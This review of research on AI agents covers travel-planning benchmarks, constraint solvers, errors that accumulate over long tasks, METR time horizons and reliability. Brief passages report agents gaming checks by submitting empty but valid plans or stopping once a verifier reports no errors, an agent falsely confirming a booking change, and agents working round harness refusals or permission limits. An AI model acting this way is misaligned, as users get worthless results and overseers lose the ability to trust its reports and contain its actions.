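Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, 80 on travel tasks and 60 on shopping tasks. They sorted the errors into three types, and one attempt could contain several.

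In information failures, the agent calls the wrong tool, does not look up a fact it needs, or misreports a fact it found. For example, it may retrieve a price of ¥100 but write ¥150 in the plan. Agents often skipped finding the travel time between two places, which takes several lookups, and they skipped it more often as the number of attractions grew.

In local reasoning failures, the agent has the information but makes a choice that conflicts with it, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats. Most of these errors involved hidden constraints, with 86 cases in travel and 21 in shopping.

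Global failures were the most common type, with 101 cases in travel and 52 in shopping. They include overlapping appointments, a missed combination of coupons, and the same kind of restaurant day after day. However, the categories describe what is wrong with the final plan, which may not be where the error began. If two visits overlap because the agent never looked up a transfer time, the error counts as a global failure even though a missing lookup caused it.

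Thinking before acting raised the share of correct travel plans from 0.4% to 35.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 6.7% to 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 also made about 224 tool calls per task, so its result depended on a lot of checking as well as thinking.

Some constraints are not in the database either. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 533 solvable trips to plan, many for travellers whose needs the request doesn't spell out, such as a family with children or a disabled person. GPT-5.6, the strongest of 15 models, got everything right on 46.2% of them, and the median model did so on 6.6%. GPT-5.6 passed each of the other checks on at least 86.7% of the tasks where that check applied, but it met the unstated needs on only 46.3%.

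That last figure depends on a table in which the researchers specified the facilities each type of traveller requires. An agent that books a hotel with some other sensible facility gets no credit. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from disagreement about what a family needs.

### The collapse near ten constraints

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTravel*, concentrated on trips in which one appointment restricts all the others. Their 150 tasks, set in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence, have more than 15 constraints each on average. The hard ones concern time. If visit i starts at sᵢ and ends at fᵢ, and visit j comes next, then

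sⱼ ≥ fᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ

where τᵢⱼ is the travel time and δⱼ is the time to allow for queues and security. Each visit also has to fit the opening hours and last long enough, and some can start only at fixed times. *WorldTravel* uses "soft" for requirements on cost and choice of hotel, which it scores only in plans that meet all the hard constraints. These are still requirements with a right answer, so the word means something different here from a preference that the traveller can give up.

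GPT-5.2 was again the best model. Its plans met 78% of the hard constraints on average, but only 32.7% of the plans met every one. When the agent had to read the same facts from pictures of web pages, that share fell to 19.3%. Five people with graduate-level education produced feasible plans 77.9% of the time on a sample of 30 tasks. These scores date from February 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

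The researchers then tested whether the difficulty lay in finding the facts. They took the 30 tasks with the most fixed appointments and put all the opening hours, time slots, visit lengths and travel times into the prompt. GPT-5.2 solved 11 of the 30 tasks both with and without this information. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained one task, DeepSeek V3.2 gained none, and Doubao 1.8 Pro lost three. Models given all these facts still often failed to fit the appointments together. With only 30 tasks, the test could have missed a moderate benefit, but probably not one large enough to bring GPT-5.2 up to the human level.

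Telling the models to ignore cost and hotel choice also barely helped GPT-5.2, which solved one more task out of 150. But Doubao solved 14 more, so the extra requirements seem to distract some weaker models.

Success fell steeply as the number of hard constraints rose:

| Hard constraints in the task | Feasible plans, average over models |
|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% |
| 8–9 | 18.3% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% |
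| 12 or more | 3.1% |

Some decline is inevitable because each added constraint is another chance to fail. But if a model met each constraint independently at the rate implied by the first row, it would still succeed about 19% of the time with 10 or 11 constraints. The observed rate is 3.4%, so either the constraints interfere with one another or tasks with more constraints are harder in other ways.

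*WorldTravel* describes ten constraints as a capacity limit. The number is probably specific to these models and tasks, as GPT-5.2 stayed above 40% up to nine constraints and still scored 13.5% at 10 or 11. GPT-5.2 also did slightly better on the 30 tasks with the most fixed appointments than on the full set (36.7% against 32.7%), even though fixed appointments should make a schedule tighter. Counting them therefore doesn't capture what makes a task hard.

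*TravelEval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, with groups of requests that keep the trip the same and add preferences one at a time. Performance also dropped sharply here instead of declining evenly. As preferences accumulated, agents tended to keep to numerical limits such as the budget and neglect what the traveller had asked for.

### Why success on formal tasks doesn't carry over

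GPT-5 solved 57% of the large formal planning tasks in the previous section but got only 18.9% of its DeepPlanning trips fully right. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of those formal tasks than the strongest classical planner. On *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for geographic agents, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 97.1% of the checks on whether a trip was possible, but its pass rate on most of the route checks was only about 19 to 21%.

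Strict scoring doesn't explain the difference, because a formal plan also fails if a single step is invalid. Missing information explains some of it, since DeepPlanning's agents skipped lookups and WorldTravel's did worse when web pages were given as pictures. But GPT-5.2 did no better on the hardest WorldTravel schedules when it was given the facts. Repeating that experiment on DeepPlanning, with the relevant records in the prompt, would show how far the result generalises.

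An agent may also fail to recognise a fact as a constraint. A formal planning file specifies that a truck must be in the same city as the package, but when a traveller mentions two small children, the agent has to infer what they need. One could measure this effect by running TREK twice, once with the original requests and once with the required facilities written out. If GPT-5.6's score on those needs rose to the level of its other scores, the problem would be recognising them.

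The number of valid plans probably matters as well. Most Blocksworld tasks have many solutions, and moving every block to the table and then rebuilding the towers always works. The travel tests are designed to leave few alternatives. DeepPlanning has one best solution per task, and *WorldTravel* blocks time slots so that often only one itinerary works. A simple repeated procedure is unlikely to find that solution, so the agent has to search among combinations and undo early choices. This explanation also fits the models' weak results on Sokoban.

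To test whether search is the bottleneck, one could reopen blocked time slots in the same *WorldTravel* task while keeping the number of constraints fixed. If success rose quickly with the number of valid itineraries, search would be the bottleneck. One could also let the agents write and run a search program. If the program solved schedules that the model could not solve in its reasoning, the model understood the constraints well enough to write them down and lacked only a reliable way to search.

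Results from another field suggest that such programs would help. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 35 space missions to plan, in seven families such as scheduling observations and placing relay satellites. The agents had two hours per mission, could write and run code, and had a verifier, a program that checks timing, geometry and resources. The best agent's average score over a family's five missions was higher than the best specialised solver's in four of the seven families. The solvers scored much higher in two others, by 86 to 73 on covering a region and 96 to 69 on stereo images.

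Those solvers were good reference points but did not give proven optima, and five missions per family is a small sample. Still, the missions involve thousands of possible observations and tightly coupled limits. A language model that writes a program can evidently handle more constraints than one that must keep the whole schedule in its reasoning.

### Solvers and checkers

An obvious remedy is to leave the search to software that handles constraints exactly. *WorldTravel* describes an approach in which a language model translates the request into logical and arithmetic conditions, and a solver then finds a plan that satisfies them. For the trip in the example, the translation would be

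arrival(train) ≤ 14:00

fare(train) + price(hotel) + taxis(hotel) ≤ 300

A solver would return the early train and the outer hotel. It can also prove that no valid plan exists, for example after the agent has booked the central hotel.

The guarantee covers only the conditions in the translation. If the translation omits the two taxis, at €40 each, the solver will compute a total of €250 and accept the plan, even though the real total is €330. Somebody has to make sure that the translation includes every constraint. An engineer can write the general form in advance for a familiar kind of request, such as a trip with a budget. For an unusual request, the language model has to do the translation, and it may miss the same hidden constraints that it would have missed when planning.

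The language model can do the planning itself by proposing a plan, getting a list of violations from a checker, and revising. Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues call this arrangement LLM-Modulo, and they use several checkers for different kinds of constraint. Checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one, so a checker can be a short program, but it needs the same formal constraints as a solver. Researchers have already written these constraints for benchmarks in order to score the plans, but a real traveller's request doesn't include them.

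In AstroAgentBench, agents could use the verifier to correct their own programs. One agent's simulation of satellite orbits was off by more than 17 kilometres, and the verifier rejected a camera angle of 30.041 degrees because the limit was 30. The agent fixed its simulation and produced a valid plan. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 never called the verifier in the five regional coverage missions and averaged 21 points, while two systems that called it every time averaged more than 70. Another agent called it often but scored only 18, so feedback is of little use without a good search.

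An agent can also pass the checks without doing the task. For example, a schedule with no observations breaks no limits. Wang and colleagues found that 9.1% of all runs ended with a valid but worthless plan, and some agents stopped as soon as the verifier reported no errors. Chen and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in travel planning, where a plan can meet every constraint and still send the visitor back and forth across the city. Evaluating soft constraints therefore requires measuring a plan's quality as well as listing its violations.

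Changing only the prompt has done less. Chen and colleagues tried four common reasoning strategies with seven models and found no consistent improvement.

### Backtracking and splitting the work

*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) checks each choice as an agent plans a trip, rather than only checking the finished plan, so it can catch overspending early. A coordinator gives each day a city and a suggested budget, and separate copies of the same model plan the days in parallel. A shared record tracks total spending, the places already chosen and the mode of transport, and rejects any choice that would exceed the budget or repeat a restaurant. If one day proves impossible to plan, the system restores the record to an earlier state and the coordinator divides the trip differently.

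On TravelPlanner, 52.7% of this system's plans passed every check, compared with 44.0% for a system that plans the days in sequence and uses the same 8-billion-parameter model, training method and tools. The sequential system's results ranged from 32.5% to 50.4% over four training runs, so its best run came close, but the new system's results were much more consistent.

On a separate set of requests, the full system scored 52.8%. Removing the coordinator alone lowered this to 39.8%, removing the shared record alone to 43.2%, and removing backtracking alone (the procedure for rejecting and redividing the work) to 48.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from dividing the budget sensibly at the start and checking it throughout. Backtracking contributed less, partly because the first division worked 89% of the time.

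Splitting the work saves time but adds some computation. A seven-day trip took 72 seconds instead of 190, although the copies together used 210 seconds of computing and about 15% more tokens. Travel is unusually easy to divide into days, because the days share a budget and a list of restaurants but otherwise affect one another little. *WorldTravel*'s single days full of fixed appointments would be much harder to split.

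Bui and colleagues attribute the sequential system's failures to the model gradually paying less attention to the budget as search results pile up in the context. On five-day trips, the sequential system's plans were within budget 98% of the time on day one and 42% on day five, compared with 99% and 91% for the new system. If these figures refer to spending so far, some of the decline would happen anyway, because the total only grows. The difference between the systems on day five is real, but the new system's shared record blocks overspending whatever the model attends to, so the comparison doesn't show that lost attention caused the failures.

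Backtracking also requires that the agent can still undo its choices. In TravelPlanner, a booking is only a line in a draft, so the agent can delete it. But if an agent has paid €170 for a non-refundable hotel, restoring an earlier record doesn't return the money. An agent making non-refundable bookings should finish planning before it pays for anything, then pay first for whatever has the fewest alternatives.

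### Treating a constraint as binding

An agent with a hard limit of €300 may produce a €310 plan because it added up the prices wrongly. It may also exceed the limit deliberately, treating it as a soft constraint and choosing a better hotel for another €10. Both plans fail the same check. A solver or checker would help with the arithmetic, but an agent that treats the limit as negotiable could ignore the result.

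One way to distinguish the cases is to tell the agent about the violation and see whether it revises the plan. Tasks with no valid solution also help, because the agent must either break a constraint or report that it can't do the task. TREK contains 267 such tasks, in which the budget is too low, a flight doesn't exist, or the user insists on a hotel that isn't there. GPT-5.6 refused and named the right reason in 97.0% of them, while Qwen3-Next-80B did so in 23.2%. The low score could mean that the model didn't detect that the request was impossible, or that it did and returned a plan anyway.

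A permission limits what the agent may do while pursuing its goal. A traveller might let an agent search for hotels but not pay for one, or use one account but not another. The agent can break such a rule and still produce a plan that looks perfect, so a check of the final plan can miss the violation.

*CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for tool use under complex constraints, distinguishes constraints that the model never broke from those it broke at first but later satisfied. Its lenient score accepts both, while its strict score accepts only runs without any violation. The lenient score is sensible for a draft budget, where a corrected error is harmless, but the strict score is more appropriate if an agent pays without permission and then cancels, because the payment has already gone through.

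A harness can enforce some permissions by refusing a tool call, but the agent may look for another way to get the same result. Skill at finding alternatives helps an agent book a trip when a train is full, but it makes the agent harder to contain if the agent treats a refusal as an obstacle to plan around.

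## Carrying out a long plan without losing track

An agent with a valid plan can still fail while following it. Suppose the traveller's agent has chosen the early train and the outer hotel. It still has to pick the right date, copy the fare correctly, subtract it from the budget, and keep track of what is left until it reaches the hotel's payment page. Each step is easy, but the agent has to get all of them right.

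*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning from execution, which means carrying out the plan. It argues that researchers often mistake failures of execution for failures of reasoning. Its main example is an experiment by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning models failed at puzzles once the puzzles became long enough. The models had followed the correct plan for many steps before they went wrong, so the failure was probably in execution rather than planning.

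### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of getting t steps right in a row is pᵗ. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to a chosen success rate s:

pᴴ = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

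| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes its horizon (the length of task it can finish) ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so each doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slow while the horizon grows exponentially.

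The formula rests on two assumptions: errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and the agent never recovers from one. Real agents do recover. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, only the remaining 1 − r do any damage, and the effective accuracy per step becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the effective success rate per step is 1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999. An agent that makes an error every hundred steps but repairs nine in ten therefore has the same horizon as one that makes an unrepaired error every thousand steps. This works only if the agent notices the error, the repair doesn't cause another, and the damage is reversible. A malformed tool call meets these conditions because the harness returns an error message and nothing has changed, but a non-refundable booking for the wrong night can't be reversed.

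Steps also differ in difficulty. If a task has 68 trivial steps and one that the agent gets right half the time, the agent succeeds about half the time, the same as if it had a 99% chance of getting each of the 69 steps right. But in the first case, taking more care on the trivial steps would help almost not at all.

### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test execution alone, with no need for planning or knowledge from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The model keeps a running sum that starts at zero. At each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to the sum. If the first two words are "apple" (40) and "chair" (−15), the correct answers are 40 and 25. The model doesn't need to plan because the words it receives determine what to look up and in what order.

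The researchers tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for far more turns than smaller ones, although the dictionary gave every model the same knowledge. Combining several answers from one model did not produce a comparable gain.

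By the formula, a horizon of 15 steps corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per step, so the models must have done worse on later turns than on the first. Part of the reason may be that the first turn is easier, because the sum starts at zero and the turn requires a lookup but no real addition. First-turn accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model performs a full step.

However, accuracy kept falling over the rest of the run. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model correctly added the new number to its own previous sum, so an early mistake did not automatically make every later turn wrong. They considered two explanations for the decline. Models may get worse as the context grows, whatever it contains, or they may be more likely to make mistakes when the context contains their own earlier mistakes, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

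To separate the two explanations, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of these wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still below its initial level, which fits the first explanation. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The context was equally long each time, so its length can't explain this additional drop.

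Model size helped with only one of these problems. Given a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100, but errors planted in that history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, so they may treat a record full of mistakes as a sign that another mistake comes next. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good worked examples.

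Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B's flawless runs ended so early, because a run has no mistakes in its history until the first one. It matters only once an agent continues after a mistake, which is also when the agent can recover. The formula's two assumptions are therefore connected. An agent that can continue after an error may make its next one sooner if the first stays in its context.

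### Thinking and the length of a single turn

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write a chain of thought did not prevent self-conditioning. Their accuracy still fell as the number of planted errors rose.

The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught the thinking models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, the harness may have helped by removing their earlier thoughts, so that they worked out each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but deleting old turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking, so removing earlier text probably accounts for some of the benefit. Asking models to check their own answers did not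 fully solve the problem.

Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six words. With it, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432, and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error every 9,800 steps and Claude one every 1,900. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well handle longer lists.

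Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that most of the steps in adding 2,176 numbers don't depend on one another, since a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups. They call progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks. "Necessary" seems too strong for an agent that can use a calculator or write a few lines of code, because it wouldn't need to do the sum in its reasoning. Such an agent would still have to call the right tools reliably and combine results that no program can combine for it.

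The horizon in steps doesn't carry over to other tasks, because an agent on a website has many possible actions, often several correct routes, and steps of very unequal difficulty. The artificial task does show that a model can fail at a long task even when it has nothing to plan. Self-conditioning may carry over to other tasks, since Sinha and colleagues also found it in ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA.

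### Keeping track of the state

In the running-sum task, an agent could discard everything except the dictionary and the latest total. Real tasks rarely make it so clear what to keep. The traveller's agent has to retain the €300 limit, the fare it has paid and the fact that the late train won't arrive in time, but not the full text of every timetable. It may look up the late train again if it forgets when that train arrives, or overspend if it forgets the fare.

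One common solution is a summary. When the context gets long, the harness asks the model to summarise the older turns, then deletes them. With M(k) for the summary and w for the number of recent turns left whole, the context before turn k becomes

H(k) = (P, M(k), S(k−w), …, S(k−1))

Alternatively, the agent can write notes or a to-do list to a file. The file remains when text is deleted from the context, but it helps only if the agent rereads it. The harness can also start a fresh context for part of the task, with only the instructions for that part, and return only the result. Context-Folding, which Albayaydh and colleagues describe, does this within a single agent. The agent branches off to work on a subtask, then replaces the whole branch with a short summary.

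Each method can also preserve a mistake. If the agent misreads the €140 fare as €104 and puts €104 in its summary, the next context starts with the wrong fare and without the deleted page that could have revealed the error. Summarizing should reduce self-conditioning because it removes the record of earlier mistakes, but any error that gets into the summary becomes harder to correct.

Without such measures, long histories can severely degrade an agent's performance. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came at the end of a longer interaction. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the original goal or got stuck in loops, even though the information they needed was still in the context. In another study they cite, coding agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed,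 repeated calls that had failed, and wrote redundant summaries that took up more of the context.

An external record can help an agent a lot in carrying out a long plan. Removing the shared record from Bui and colleagues' (2026) travel planner lowered its share of valid plans by nearly ten percentage points. But that record also blocked any choice that broke the budget, so the drop reflects the loss of budget enforcement as well as the loss of memory. Wang and colleagues' (2026) experiments with deleted reasoning isolate the effect of memory better, and they support storing information in files. Clearing an agent's thoughts did no harm once the relevant code was on disk.

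### Measuring length in human time

Steps are a poor unit for comparing tasks, since one step may be a mouse click and another the design of a program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time instead. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each task in a suite, mostly by paying them to do it, and then run each agent six times per task. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A fitted curve gives the probability q that the agent completes a task that takes a person time T. In its usual form, it is

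q = 1 / (1 + (T / T₅₀)ᵇ)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run on its own or how many steps it takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. By that standard, GPT-5's sum of 2,176 numbers is a short task. METR put the same model's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals another fault.

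Even among tasks as long as a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure therefore came from tasks it couldn't do, which more careful execution would not have fixed.

The 80% horizon supports the same conclusion. If agents made fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32. But according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models in early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, which is only an eighth as long. Even short tasks sometimes contain something the agent can't handle. Uncertainty about task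 lengths exaggerates the gap, though. In a March analysis, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for it might, very roughly, lower the 50% horizon of leading models by 30% and raise the 80% horizon by 20%, which would reduce the ratio between them from eight to a little under five.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports the main result, which is that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgment.

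Time horizons are clearly growing, but their exact length is uncertain. In May, METR was still warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the new suite adds longer tasks whose human times are estimates. The old suite already relied on estimates for most of its longest tasks, as METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Each doubling of the horizon also may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

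Figures from real work are lower. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

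An agent with a horizon of 40 hours should do much better than 46%. If its 80% horizon were an eighth of that, METR's curve would predict success on about 85% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents may not be the model METR tested, and the two organisations judge success differently, but the nature of the tasks probably explains much of the gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check, and METR measures their length by how long a skilled newcomer would take. A company's researchers give agents work that depends on earlier conversations and an existing code base. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

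### Succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on average may still be unreliable. A hotel that handles the same kind of request every day needs to know how likely its agent is to get the request right twenty times in a row. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If qₓ is the probability of success on task x, pass^k is the average of qₓᵏ over all tasks. τ-Bench, the test of customer service agents, already used pass^k in 2024.

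*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, Microsoft's benchmark of 507 office tasks from online retail, travel, car insurance, and support desks at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer, who reveals some facts only when asked, and must follow a written policy of up to about 3,700 words. A program then checks whether the databases contain the required changes and no others. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

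| Model | Success in a single attempt | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | Success rate on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points in single attempts, but by 30 points in the share of tasks solved every time. Claude solves nearly half the tasks reliably and usually fails at the others. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰ ≈ 0.0003). Kimi-K3 solves far fewer tasks reliably and succeeds about half the time on a typical remaining task. Claude's pattern is more useful to a business, which could find out which tasks Claude handles and give it only those.

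The tasks are short, averaging about six actions. GPT-6 Astra, the model credited with a horizon of a work week, succeeded in 58.3% of single attempts. Plan length can't explain its difficulty with these tasks, and recovering from errors seems to be a large part of the problem. Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by their most obvious symptom. In 80% of them on average, and 97% for GPT-6 Astra, the agent had not recovered from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes it continued as if the action had worked. They caution that these symptoms aren't necessarily causes, so an attempt in this group may have failed for another reason as well.

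Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of how such a failure looks to the customer. A guest asks for a quiet room, and the agent finds the booking and confirms that it has added the request. But the special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. In the terms used above, this agent's share of repaired errors is zero because it never detected the error.

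Agents' accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of new models, but their reliability improved only slightly, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The tracker evaluates 15 agents on two benchmarks, with twelve measures of how consistent, predictable, robust and safe they are. Reliability improved moderately on highly structured tasks and hardly at all on open-ended ones.

Repeated attempts can sometimes make up for inconsistency. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the ThinkingBox tasks at least once in 20 attempts. But the agent or its user has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ten leading agents often could not. The benchmark also resets its databases after every attempt, whereas a real agent that refunds the wrong order has already sent the money before it tries again.

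## Why agentic behaviour is made of composed parts

A real task requires tool use, planning, constraint checking and careful execution together. Researchers call such behaviour compositional when it consists of smaller parts, each working on the result of another. But the word covers three claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

The chaining claim is that a trajectory is a series of state changes, each applied to the result of the last. If f₁ is the change that the first action makes, f₂ the change that the second makes, and so on, an agent that starts in state s₀ ends in

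sₙ = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(s₀)) …)

This is why order matters. A truck that leaves before anyone loads it arrives without the package. But the equation also holds for an agent that picks its actions at random, so it doesn't explain what makes an agent competent.

The recombination claim is that varied tasks require sequences of steps that no training set could fully cover, so an agent has to combine familiar steps in new ways. The reuse claim is that a particular model learns parts in some tasks and uses them systematically in others. Only experiments on that model can show whether it does.

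### Counting the combinations

The argument that agents recombine skills is mostly arithmetic. An agent with 20 skills can form 20⁶ = 64,000,000 different six-step chains. A training set with a million of these chains would cover about 1.6% of them, and adding a seventh step would multiply the total by 20.

This overstates the problem, because most of those chains make no sense. An agent can't pay for a hotel before it has chosen one. If only three skills can sensibly follow each skill, the number of chains falls to 20 × 3⁵ = 4,860, and a training set could include them all. But each skill has to work with different content. Booking a room involves a particular hotel, date and price, so even one fixed chain can arise in far more situations than a training set could include.

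*Skill-Mix* (2023) applied a similar argument to writing. It asked models for short texts that each illustrate several skills on a given topic, and estimated how many such texts the training data could contain if skills and topics occurred independently. A model that produces enough correct texts must be writing some whose combination of skills and topic never appeared in training. This conclusion depends on the independence assumption, because if some skills often occur together, the training data could contain more of these combinations than estimated.

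A large number of combinations doesn't have to mean a large amount of training. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, studied tasks that consist of T steps, with D possible operations at each step. They proved that a suitable learner needs only about

D × ln(100DT)

randomly chosen training tasks to have at least a 98% chance of identifying a new task from demonstrations of it. For 20 skills in chains of six, that is 20 × ln(12,000), or about 188 tasks out of 64 million.

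The number is so small because the learner only needs examples of every skill in every position, not of every chain. After n random tasks, the chance that a particular skill has never appeared in a particular position is less than e^(−n/20), which is about 1 in 12,000 for n = 188. There are 20 × 6 = 120 pairs of skill and position, so the chance that at least one pair is missing is at most about 1%.

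The theorem assumes that the training tasks are a uniform random sample, each with unlimited examples, and that the learner can tell the operations apart by their results. Agents are rarely trained under these conditions, since some combinations are common and others never occur. The learner in the proof also treats a skill in second position as unrelated to the same skill in third position. Small transformers (the type of network behind language models) seem to share this limitation, because those that Abedsoltan and colleagues trained did no better than chance when a part appeared in a position it had never occupied in training.

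### From varied tasks to reused parts

The argument that competent agents must be compositional runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent completes a long task through a chain of steps.
2. Varied tasks require chains that the agent didn't meet in training.
3. An agent can succeed at such chains only by reusing parts that it learned in others.
4. Therefore, an agent that succeeds at varied tasks reuses parts.

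The third step needs evidence. An agent might succeed at a new task because it closely resembles one from training, or because the environment lets it try things until something works. The conclusion also applies only to agents that do succeed at varied tasks. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, an agent that is skilled at the parts of a task does not reliably succeed at the whole task.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells an older example of the same problem from the philosopher of language Gareth Evans. Evans imagined a language with 10 names and 10 predicates, which make 100 possible sentences. A speaker could learn the 20 words and a rule for combining them, or could memorize all 100 sentences separately. Either speaker could use all 100 sentences correctly, so the fact that the language has parts does not show that a speaker uses them. To tell the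 two speakers apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and testing whether the speaker understands it with the other nine predicates.

The same test works for agents. Suppose an agent can do ten operations, such as saving, renaming and sharing a file, in each of ten programs. Someone then shows it how to save a file in a similar eleventh program. The agent should be able to do the other nine operations there if it has learned the operations as parts, but not if it has learned 100 separate routines.

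Researchers disagree about how well neural networks do on such tests. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that they still lack human-like systematic compositionality, but Russin and colleagues suggest that pretraining on large amounts of text can teach a model to combine what it knows in new ways.

### Skills with a beginning and an end

To ask whether an agent reuses parts, we need to know what counts as a part. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave a definition that researchers still use. They call a course of action that extends over time an option, and it has three components:

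- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option
- a policy π, which picks the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state

Opening a door is an example of an option. The agent can start it only where there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always ends after one step.

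Two options, a and b, can be combined into a longer option, ab. The agent runs a until it stops, then runs b, skipping b if a stopped outside b's initiation set. Since ab is also an option, the agent can combine it with others to form even longer options.

An agent that combines options needs memory, because the right action can depend on which option is running as well as on the current state. On a hotel's web page, an agent comparing prices should go back to the search results, while one making a booking should click through to payment. A language model agent keeps track of the running option in its context.

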